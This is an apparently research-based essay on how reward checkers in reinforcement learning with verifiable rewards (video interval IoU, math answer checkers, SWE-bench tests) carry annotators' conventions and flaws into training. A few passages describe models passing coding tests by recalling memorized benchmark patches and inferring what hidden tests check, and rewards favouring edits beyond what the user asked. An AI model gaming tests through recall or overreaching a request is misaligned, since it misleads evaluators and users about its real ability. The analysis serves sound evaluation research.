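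The reward in these experiments was plain IoU. The average reward stopped rising after about 310 steps, and scores on the hand-labelled test sets fell if training continued. This may be because a model that reliably finds the event has little left to learn except the edges, including any quirks in the training labels. The team did not test this explanation, and ordinary overtraining could have the same effect.

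The team also chose its examples by difficulty, defined as 1 minus the IoU between the untrained model's answer and the reference, and found that harder examples produced better models up to a point. In the pouring example, a model that answers 10 to 13 seconds when the reference is 8 to 15 has found the event exactly, yet the example has a difficulty of 0.57. This may do little harm when the labels are careful, but with labels like those in Charades-STA, the same method would favour examples where the model's answer differs from the annotators' habits, along with examples whose references are wrong.

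### Are the TimeLens labels nearer to the intent?

Several findings support treating the TimeLens labels as correct and the original ones as flawed. Otani and colleagues' five annotators, who were not involved in TimeLens, also marked much shorter moments than the benchmark. On 872 sentences that TimeLens kept unchanged, Xu and colleagues found that RELAY, which was trained on neither label set, matched the new intervals 41.7 per cent of the time and the original ones 26.4 per cent. The original intervals matched the new ones on only 36.1 per cent of these sentences, so RELAY agreed with the careful relabelling more often than the benchmark's own references did.

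General-purpose models from large companies show the same pattern. In the *TimeLens* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 25.5 per cent on the original test to 61.1 on the new one, and GPT-5 rose from 18.3 to 42.0. These figures are weaker evidence about edges, because most of the queries changed too. Agreement among models is also poor evidence of what people want. RELAY's median interval of 2.9 seconds is well below the 4.2 that people marked, so such models may tend to mark moments too tightly.

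The TimeLens labels also seem to contain a convention. Adding two seconds to each side of RELAY's answers raised its agreement with Otani and colleagues' annotators from 43.2 to 57.2 per cent, but its agreement with the TimeLens labels barely changed, from 41.7 to 41.6. If both groups had marked moments alike, we would expect the margin to help in both cases. TimeLens annotators may have drawn tighter intervals than people do without instructions, since their rule was to leave out anything that did not fit the description. This comparison is indirect because it uses different sets of sentences and compares the median of several people with a single agreed interval.

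Disagreement between annotators also limits how exact any reference can be. Otani and colleagues' annotators matched one another on 67.2 per cent of sentences at an IoU of 0.5 but on only 37.6 per cent at 0.7. Most of these sentences therefore have a range of acceptable start and end times, and the TimeLens rule selects the tight end of that range. Someone measuring how long a door stays open needs tight edges, but someone cutting clips for a film may want to include the hand reaching for the handle.

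The TimeLens labels are probably the better guide for a user who takes the query literally. They correct real errors and agree better with predictions from systems not trained on the original labels. Their rule is also written down, so users can at least judge whether it suits them. A model trained on these labels will still inherit that rule. Whether a tight interval is better than one with a lead-in depends on the user, and neither group of annotators consulted users.

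### Boxes around objects

Extra margin in the reference lowers IoU more for image boxes than for video intervals, because a box has two dimensions. If a reference interval is 20 per cent longer than an exact answer inside it, the IoU is 1/1.2, or 0.83. If a reference box is 20 per cent wider and 20 per cent taller than an exact answer inside it, the IoU is 1/1.44, or 0.69. With a pass mark of 0.5, an exact interval passes even when the reference is twice as long, but an exact box fails once the reference is more than about 41 per cent wider and taller.

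Objects usually have visible outlines, however, so annotators have less freedom in drawing a box than in marking the start of an action. The average IoU of 0.88 between careful annotators on Pascal VOC corresponds to a difference of only about three pixels on each side of a 100-by-100-pixel box. GRPO can still magnify a gap that small because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The closest parallel to the Charades-STA result is Penquitt and colleagues' relabelling of the KITTI street scenes, which also reversed the ranking of two models. But that reversal mainly concerned which distant cars should be boxed at all, and the detector that lost its lead had learned directly from labels, not from a reward. The KITTI result supports the view that models learn an image dataset's rules about what to mark. The evidence that rewards pass on annotators' conventions about exactly where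 to place a box's edges is much weaker than the equivalent evidence for video.

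## Answer keys and answer formats in mathematics

A reference writer's habits should be easier to keep out of the reward in mathematics than in video, as long as the checker recognizes every form a correct answer can take. A program can often prove that two mathematical expressions are equal, but it cannot settle when someone in a video begins to open a refrigerator.

### From response to reward

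A typical checker works in three steps. It first extracts the final answer from the response. Prompts usually tell the model to put this answer in a typeset box, which a program can find easily, as in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). A grader described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead takes the last number in the response, so it would return 30 instead of 12 if the response ended with "12 of the 30 students". Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

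The checker then normalizes the answer to remove trivial differences, for example by deleting spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it compares the result with the reference, either character by character, numerically within a small tolerance, or symbolically with an algebra program such as SymPy. If the reference is √2/2, the answer 1/√2 fails a character comparison but passes a numerical one. If the reference is x² − 1, the answer (x − 1)(x + 1) needs a symbolic comparison, because neither expression has a single numerical value.

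Habits can enter at every step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, give examples of equivalent answers that a rule-based checker may reject:

| Reference | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Spaces |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Unit |
| 2:1 | 2/1 | Notation for a ratio |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Exact or rounded |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Order of a set |
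| Any odd number of participants | odd | Wording |

The programmer alone is responsible for the rejection over spaces, since no key writer means anything by them. Both contribute to the rejection of the ratio, because the key writer chose the colon and the program does not treat 2:1 and 2/1 as equal. The rounded number is a harder case, because 85.71 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value.

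Even a program that perfectly recognizes equivalent expressions cannot correct for some conventions of answer-key writers. Suppose the prompt is "Give a number whose square is 9" and the key has 3. The answer −3 is also correct, but the program will reject it because 3 and −3 are not equal. Always giving the positive root is a convention, and only a key with both roots or a check that squares the answer would remove its effect. If the prompt were "Find all solutions of x² = 9", the same key would be an error, because the task requires both roots. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, guards against rejecting valid alternatives by having reviewers confirm that each checker tests for a class of valid objects and not just the stored one.

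### Xin's rewritten answers

Xin's audit measures the programmer's contribution separately. It rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop to 1/2, and submits the result as if a model had written it. Any rejection must then be a false negative, so nobody has to judge the answer. Other rewrites change the meaning, such as by adding 1, so any acceptance is a false positive.

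Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the answers came from well-known mathematics datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1 per cent of the dataset answers. The first column below shows Xin's scores, which cover only the forms each checker is meant to handle. The second column also includes the remaining equivalent forms and is calculated from Xin's counts.

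| Checker | Accepted, forms in scope (%) | Accepted, all equivalent forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison, as in *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2 | 87 |
| String, then number, then symbol | 87.3 | 87 |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9 | 80 |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | 42 |

String comparison ranks first because its scope is narrow. It rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets, but the audit does not count these rejections against it. A rejection has the same effect on a model in training whether or not the checker's documentation warned of it.

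Differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures of math-verify's default setting. That share is inflated because half of all the equivalent rewrites were of this kind, but the checker still rejected 37 per cent of these rewrites and only about 3 per cent of the others. The three-stage checker in the second row accepted every equivalent answer it could process, but it crashed or ran out of time on the remaining 12.7 per cent. If the training code gives such cases a reward of 0, it penalizes the model just as if the checker had rejected the answer.

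The same checker also makes a regular false positive. It accepts a number if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

The answer 9,001 fails against a reference of 9,000 because its relative error is 0.00011, while 10,001 passes against 10,000 because its relative error is exactly 0.0001. The checker rejected all 1,081 answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. In a counting problem whose answer is 12,000, it would therefore accept 12,001, which is wrong. Using a fixed number of decimal places causes a similar problem for small numbers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a tolerance of two decimal places for inexact decimals, and a checker that rounds to two places treats probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 as equal.

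For some answer forms, Xin declined to say which verdict was right. For example, math-verify's default setting accepted every answer in scientific notation, while its plain setting and the string comparison accepted none. Xin treats this as an undocumented difference in what the checkers are for. Xin trained no model, so the audit describes how the checkers behave and not how they affect training. The audit's rewrites also added full stops and line breaks more often than real models do. When the test is restricted to answers from real datasets, acceptance ranges from 57.5 to 88.3 per cent, and the string comparison falls to second place.

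### How often checkers reject real answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers on model-written answers to questions from four mathematical training sets. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers as matching the reference or not. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa = 0.93).

Three popular checkers had a precision above 99 per cent on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so almost everything they accepted was right. Their average recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was only 86 per cent, and it fell to 78 per cent on the difficult Skywork-OR1 dataset. Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only those models solve, because the rules handle the answers to such questions badly.

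The gap between checkers is much wider on problems whose answers are hard to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared three checkers on 250 problems that earlier researchers had chosen for this difficulty. Two checkers in the verl training toolkit had recalls of 10.1 and 68.4 per cent, and the math-verify library had 38.6 per cent. Ordering was one cause, since math-verify could reject a set whose members the model had listed in a different order from the key. All three checkers compared the same model answers with the same keys, so the differences come entirely from the programs, though the figures are not typical of ordinary training data.

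Xu, Li and colleagues report the largest count of wrong rejections. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four answers to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected about 226,000 of the answers that had a boxed result. Two language models reviewed the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5 per cent) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

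This figure is the share of rejected answers that were right, not the false-negative rate. The models wrote about a million answers in all. If every answer outside the 226,000 was right and accepted, the false-negative rate was 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10 per cent. The actual rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the other answers had no box. Such a rate is in line with the results of Huang, Zeng and colleagues.

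The most common cause of right answers being rejected was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and mathematical notation. The rate also varied by problem source. In CN_K12, a source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were right. Such a difference could come from a source's style of writing answers or from its subject matter.

### What repairing the rejections gained

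Xu, Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems known to cause wrong rejections. In one run, Prime Verifier gave the rewards. In the other, a small language model reviewed each rejection and could overturn it. The trained models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Prime Verifier | With rejections reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
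| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

About 95 per cent of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, the set of hard-to-check problems that Tao and colleagues also used. A language model graded that test, so the second model probably solved more problems rather than just formatting its answers better. Prime Verifier graded the other three tests. These may understate what the model learned, because a more tolerant reward does less to train it to write answers in the forms that Prime Verifier accepts. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics gained a similar amount on average, from 57.17 to 59.97, but less of its gain came from HardVerify-Math.

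Huang, Zeng and colleagues found an effect of about the same size with a different training set and checker. Their model's average score over six tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0 per cent with a rule-based reward, and to 57.3 per cent when a language model reviewed the rejections. Wrong rejections thus lowered these models' average scores by two or three points, which is small compared with the overall gain from training.

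### Errors, incomplete keys and conventions

Improving the checking program does not correct errors in the answer key. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions whose developers found wrong and inconsistent keys in their data before training. They had a large language model solve each question once and a second model compare the solution with the key, which confirmed about 80 per cent of the dataset. For the rest, they generated four more solutions and accepted the key if any of them matched, which confirmed another 8 per cent.

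Some of the remaining 12 per cent of questions may have been too hard for the model, so that figure is not an error rate. The confirmed keys may also be incomplete. If a question has two valid answers and the key gives only one, the key passes as long as one solution matches it, even if the other solutions gave the second answer. The procedure is good at finding keys that no competent solver would produce, but it was not designed to detect the preferences of whoever wrote the key.

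*Fantastic Bugs* searched for flawed questions using statistical signs in how models had answered them. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, including GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Up to 84 per cent of those had real flaws, a figure that describes the suspicious questions rather than whole benchmarks. *AutoVerifier*'s developers examined 80 cases where their checker disagreed with the benchmark's label, 20 from each of four benchmarks. A related audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), separates the model's mistakes from those of the grader and the benchmark. All three use categories that correspond only roughly to error, incomplete key and convention:

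| Audit | Error in the key | Incomplete key | Difference of form or convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Bugs* | "Incorrect answer keys" | Part of "ambiguous questions" | "Grading issues", such as 4.00 for 4 |
| *AutoVerifier* | "Likely label/reference issue" | "Multiple valid answers" | Part of "true verifier error" and of "underspecified reference" |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | "Benchmark error" | Also "benchmark error" | "Grader error" |

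None of these schemes has a category for a regular habit of key writers. An auditor who sees that a checker rejected 0.5 because the key has 1/2 will call it a grading fault, which is fair, since a better grader would fix it. But the auditor then has no reason to check whether the same source always writes fractions. Checking would require comparing many keys from that source, and auditors using these schemes judge problems one at a time.

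Auditors also need conventions. The annotators for *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed written rules on notation, units and equivalent names, and settled difficult cases by discussion. Their agreement was 0.88 to 0.92, so even with shared rules they sometimes disagreed about which answers were equivalent. When Zhu and Kang re-verified their labels, they told the judge to accept "11" where the key had 11 in base 6, though a teacher setting an exercise on number bases might well mark that wrong.

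### Is answer format cheap to learn?

One defense of simple checkers is that models adapt to them. If a checker accepts only fractions in lowest terms, the model will soon write them that way, and its mathematics will be no worse. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues support this, since their models stopped using forbidden typesetting marks and ended with about the same accuracy. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that models learn to append a box to their answers to satisfy math-verify. Few users would mind a missing typesetting mark or an added box.

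Those experiments used one rule for every question, whereas a real training set combines answer keys from many writers. A model can learn to write 1/2 instead of 0.5, but it can hardly learn to predict the phrase "any odd number of participants". Even copies of the same problem may have different answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues traced RLVR datasets to their sources, and their quality score includes the share of prompts that have the same answer wherever they appear.

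The training runs of Xu, Li and colleagues suggest that adaptation is incomplete in practice. Throughout training, about 20 per cent of all the answers the model wrote were wrongly rejected. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions with low pass rates, which tends to favour questions that the checker handles badly. They also report that the share of questions with at least one wrong rejection rose to 46.7 per cent by the end of training. That share is cumulative, so it could only rise, and it does not show whether the errors became more frequent.

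A checker does the most harm when it rejects every right answer in a group. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no right answer among the eight attempts for about 50 per cent of questions, while the language models that reviewed its verdicts found none for only 35 per cent. So on about 15 per cent of questions, the model had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, because all eight rewards were 0. Wrong rejections tend to cluster on the same questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures within groups of eight answers, although shared difficulty may explain some of it.

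Xu, Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, false negatives make each update change the model less. Their proof represents the model only by its success rate, so it can show that learning slows but not whether the model shifts from one form of correct answer to another.

Researchers often avoid the problem by discarding questions that their checker cannot handle. DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems, excludes those that SymPy could not evaluate, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). A filtered version of Big-Math keeps only answers that math-verify can read. Filtering prevents many wrong rejections, but it also limits training to problems the checker can handle. Xu, Li and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems and another on Big-Math problems, using the same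 checker. The first scored 53.0 per cent on HardVerify-Math and the second scored 58.6. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the filter may not be the whole cause.

Adapting to the grader can also distort the measurement of progress. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses the same grader in training and testing. This makes the comparison consistent, but a model that only learns to write answers in the form the grader accepts will appear to have improved at mathematics.

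### When the key has one of several valid answers

The objection about format does not apply when answers differ in substance. Suppose the prompt is "Find a positive integer n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime", and the key gives the smallest, 40. The answer 41 is also valid, and easier to justify, because 41 divides every term of 41² + 41 + 41. If another response in the group gives 40 and earns the reward, the update makes every token of the response that gives 41 less probable, including the step where 41 is factored out.

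A model could adapt to this key by always looking for the smallest example. It would then do work the question did not require, and might abandon a quick, sound argument for a longer search. Fixing how the checker handles fractions or spaces would not help, because 40 and 41 are different numbers.

Even if the checker accepted both correct answers, the model might end up giving only one of them, but which one would depend on the model's existing tendencies. When the answer key lists only one, the key writer's choice determines which answer the model learns to give, and it may be one the model rarely gave before.

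### Do learned forms carry over to other tasks?

A habit that suits an answer key could do more harm in a task that has no short answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a possible example. They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asked for detailed proofs, and had experts grade them. Most of the problems did not call for a boxed answer, but many models gave one anyway.

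The habit of boxing a final answer seems to have damaged one of QwQ's solutions. The problem asked for all positive integers with a certain property, and the model correctly deduced that every even number has it. It then dismissed the possibility that the answer was not a single integer, and boxed only 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training methods such as GRPO, which reward a clearly marked final answer.

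That explanation is plausible, but it rests on an observation made while grading. Petrov and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before reinforcement learning, and the models may have picked up boxed answers from ordinary mathematical text. Training prompts also usually include an explicit instruction to box the answer, so boxing is not a convention of whoever wrote the answer key. QwQ's tendency to treat the answer as a single number is closer to such a convention, because short numerical answers are the easiest to check and filters like DeepScaleR's favour them.

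To test properly whether a form learned from an answer key spreads to tasks that do not call for it, researchers could train two models with opposite references, as in the control runs for video intervals. One key would use fractions and the other decimals. Both models would then get a task that calls for neither form, such as explaining a proof or adapting a recipe. None of the training studies described above did this, so none shows that the learned form spreads in this way.

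## Software tests written for one patch

A code checker runs the program, so it should accept fixes that behave alike, even if their code looks different. But tests call functions by name and compare their output with an expected value, and developers usually wrote these tests to check one particular fix.

### How a bug fix becomes a task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the usual method, which comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Someone files an issue, a post reporting a problem. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change containing a fix and new tests, and the project merges it. The benchmark's makers then restore the code to its state just before the change. The text of the issue becomes the prompt, and the developer's fix becomes the gold patch. Tests that fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch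 check the repair, while tests that pass both before and after check that nothing else broke. The model can read the issue and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes.

Makers of training sets also typically admit a task once they have confirmed that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that this tries the tests on only two patches, the gold one and an empty one. It confirms that V, the set of answers the checker accepts, contains the gold patch, but it does not show whether V contains the other fixes in A, the set of answers that would satisfy the person who reported the problem.

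The bug-fixing task mentioned earlier, whose tests import a function that the issue never names, is pylint-4551. Pylint is a Python code checker that includes a tool for drawing class diagrams, and the issue asks for the diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which a test file imports in its opening lines. If a model's fix draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

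The tests for sympy-18199 are too demanding in a different way, because they check for fixes the model wasn't asked to make. The issue, from a library for symbolic mathematics, reports that `nthroot_mod` misses a root when the answer should include zero. The pull request fixed this along with two other reported problems, and its tests cover all three. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often make the fix described and then fail the tests for the other two. Unlike the name `get_annotation`, those extra fixes matter to the library's users.

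Some tests require a message to have exact wording. In scikit-learn-14520, a user points out that a machine-learning library ignores a parameter called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. The test requires a warning that the parameter is being phased out, in the exact words the developers agreed on in the pull request discussion. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to find bugs as well as fix them, gives the example of a test that requires a two-part version number. A fix that turned "2.18.1" into (2, 18, 1) would fail despite being equally correct.

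The name `get_annotation` was a one-off choice, but developers regularly test the patch they have just written through its own functions and messages. That is sensible for the project, because the tests only have to catch later changes that break the code. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the tests to grade other people's fixes.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and three people rated each one. They flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer could be enough to exclude a task. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from those that remained.

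In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the screening had missed many faults. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team had rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that the description left out, as in sympy-18199. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

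OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500 if all the others are sound. *PAIChecker* (2026) examined all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 13.6 per cent. The two figures are close but partly measure different things, because 30 of the 68 tasks *PAIChecker* counts have a gold patch that was incomplete or introduced new bugs. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is lower than both.

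OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made in much the same way, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. It published the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. In 74 per cent of cases, the engineers' judgements matched the categories that the agents had assigned.

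These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, so they are easier to interpret than the 59.4 per cent, but they leave out any faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. They also include tests that are too loose, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents chose in 4.1 per cent.

A revised version followed in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents solve up to 99.4 per cent of its 642 tasks. The highest score OpenAI had cited for the old version was 80.3 per cent. Newer agents account for some of the rise, but no agent could score 99.4 per cent if the tests still regularly rejected valid fixes, unless it had other information about what the tests required.

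### The same kind of test as a training reward

Flawed tests make benchmark scores misleading, and they change the model when used in training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks taken from GitHub. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined each check in the tests that the gold patch was meant to turn from failing to passing. If either model suspected that a check could reject a correct fix, each wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative that the model that wrote it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. When their ratings differed, the models reviewed each other's patches and debated.

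Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55 per cent) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these tasks tested for behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and one task could have several faults. Zhang and colleagues treated details that a reader could infer from the repository, such as a project's naming convention, as part of the task and did not count them as faults.

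The figure depends on an AI model's judgement of what is reasonable. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld gives 963 tasks, or 48 per cent. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample without knowing the verdicts, and for 33 of 45 suspect checks, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled the detail. The audit may therefore overcount unfair tests somewhat, but not by enough to make the problem rare.

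Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on 17,861 tasks from three other collections. For each task, they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and correct patches that differed from the gold patch. They scored both kinds with the program that gives the reward in training. The tests were too strict in 17.6 per cent of tasks, rejecting a correct patch, and too loose in 30.0 per cent. In one task with an overly strict test, a tool's help text omitted an option. The model added the option to the text that `usage()` prints, which corrected the help output. The reward was still 0, because the developer had changed `usage()` to return the text instead of printing it, and the test checked the returned value.

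Differences in method help explain why 17.6 per cent is so far below 55. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single verdict, so tests that were both too strict and too loose counted only once. They also had a separate category for issues that failed to mention legitimate behaviour, which covered another 6.9 per cent of tasks. The collections differ too, with an over-restrictive share of 8 per cent in R2E-Gym and 23 per cent in SWE-rebench V2.

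To find out whether these faults matter in training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on different sets of 512 tasks. One set came from the original collection and another from the audited tasks, after the researchers had removed or repaired the flawed ones. The two sets had nearly the same average difficulty. In a further set, they replaced every original task that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts, which is a common and much cheaper way to filter tasks. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved per attempt, averaged over three runs:

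| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored higher than models trained on the original ones, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run. The audited set had fewer unfair tests, and its hardest tasks were also ones that the model could solve. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

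Tests that are too loose have a less consistent effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises, using either the original tests, about three per exercise, or about a hundred generated ones. After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger suites scored only 0.20 points higher on new exercises. About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones were wrong; most of the rest failed because of faults in the generated tests. The model already made the same kinds of mistake before training, so training seems to have selected them rather than taught them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from adding tests, but Liu and colleagues did. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks, and a model trained with the stronger tests beat one trained on the same tasks with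 the original tests at every checkpoint they compared, though in a single run.

### Lost signal, project habits and memory

These gains measure how many more bugs a model can fix, not whether it has inherited a convention. If the model never guesses the hidden detail, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so training can't reinforce the convention.

In the original set, 74 per cent of the tasks that the untrained model never solved were flawed, meaning that they had a test that rejected correct fixes, against 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. The flawed tasks it never solved made up 11.1 per cent of the groups of attempts in training, but only 0.9 per cent of the groups with differing rewards, which are the only ones the model learns from. In moto-4846, the issue names the error that a program should raise, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given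 resource." The untrained model failed all eight attempts. When the researchers added the message to the prompt, it solved seven out of eight. The model could therefore usually fix the bug, but because every attempt failed the original test, it had no differing rewards from which to learn how the project words its errors.

Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did affect training, supplying 19.5 per cent of the groups with differing rewards. The researchers could switch off every suspect check for 20 of these tasks. When they did so and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward, 30 per cent passed. In 26 of the 49 groups that had affected training, at least one attempt had failed only because of a suspect check. Training was therefore partly favouring some good fixes over others, when it should have favoured good fixes over bad ones.

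The clearest case is pandas-53409, a task from the pandas data-analysis library. The issue asks developers to phase out one way of passing in data but doesn't give the text of the deprecation warning. The hidden test requires the project's two-sentence warning word for word. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two matched the project's wording and earned the reward, while four others failed only the test of that wording. The study used Dr. GRPO, so the two rewarded attempts each had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six each had −0.25, as in the pouring example. Across two training runs, 8 attempts at this task earned the reward and 15 failed only this test. When the researchers removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed.

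The reward here favours the project's phrasing, which the model more likely remembered than picked up from the surrounding code. The warning is part of a public release of pandas, which the model may well have read before reinforcement learning began. Projects often word their warnings alike, so the code could have suggested the style, but both auditing models judged that neither the issue nor the repository supplied these exact sentences.

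OpenAI found a much larger model relying on memory in this way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The name came from text about Django in its training data, so its success is not evidence that a reward had taught it how Django's developers choose names.

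Models from several companies show this kind of memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the gold patch or exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the developers' new pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. But memorized patches do not explain every success. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on work such as restructuring code and writing tests, most passing solutions did not resemble the gold patches.

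A model that has partly memorized a name the project's developers used will sometimes write it, and a test that requires the name then rewards the recall. If this happens on many tasks, training could strengthen a general tendency to reconstruct what the developers did instead of solving the problem as stated. That would look like better bug fixing on well-known public projects but would help little with a company's private code. Testing models on code written after their training data ends would reveal such a difference.

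Showing directly that a reward teaches a project's habits would require a control run with opposite references. Here, that means two versions of one project's tests that require different styles of warning message. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this control. Their results show that strict tests waste some tasks and distort the reward on others, but they don't show that a project's style spreads.

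Rewards based on such tests could also encourage models to do more than the user asked, a habit that, unlike a function name, would apply to every project. In moto-5137, the issue is a request for one function to return long results in pages, but a test requires the same of a second function that is not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts in training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. The only attempt that earned the reward was also the only one that changed both functions. One success cannot teach a model much, but about half of the flawed tasks in the audit involved behaviour that nobody had requested.

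### Do maintainers want what the tests reward?

A project's maintainers decide which changes it accepts, so their judgement seems a natural standard for a fix. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all well behind current ones. The reviewers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing which patches came from models.

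METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore expressed every acceptance rate as a share of that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

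The maintainers objected to some patches because they didn't work, to others because they broke other code, and to others because the code quality was poor, which includes ignoring the project's standards. A patch that doesn't fix the bug clearly fails the intent, so in those cases the tests were too loose. Objections to quality are harder to classify. The person who reported the bug may never look at the code and would accept an ugly fix that works, but the maintainers have to maintain that code for years. For them, the project's style is as much a part of the task as the date format was for the law firm.

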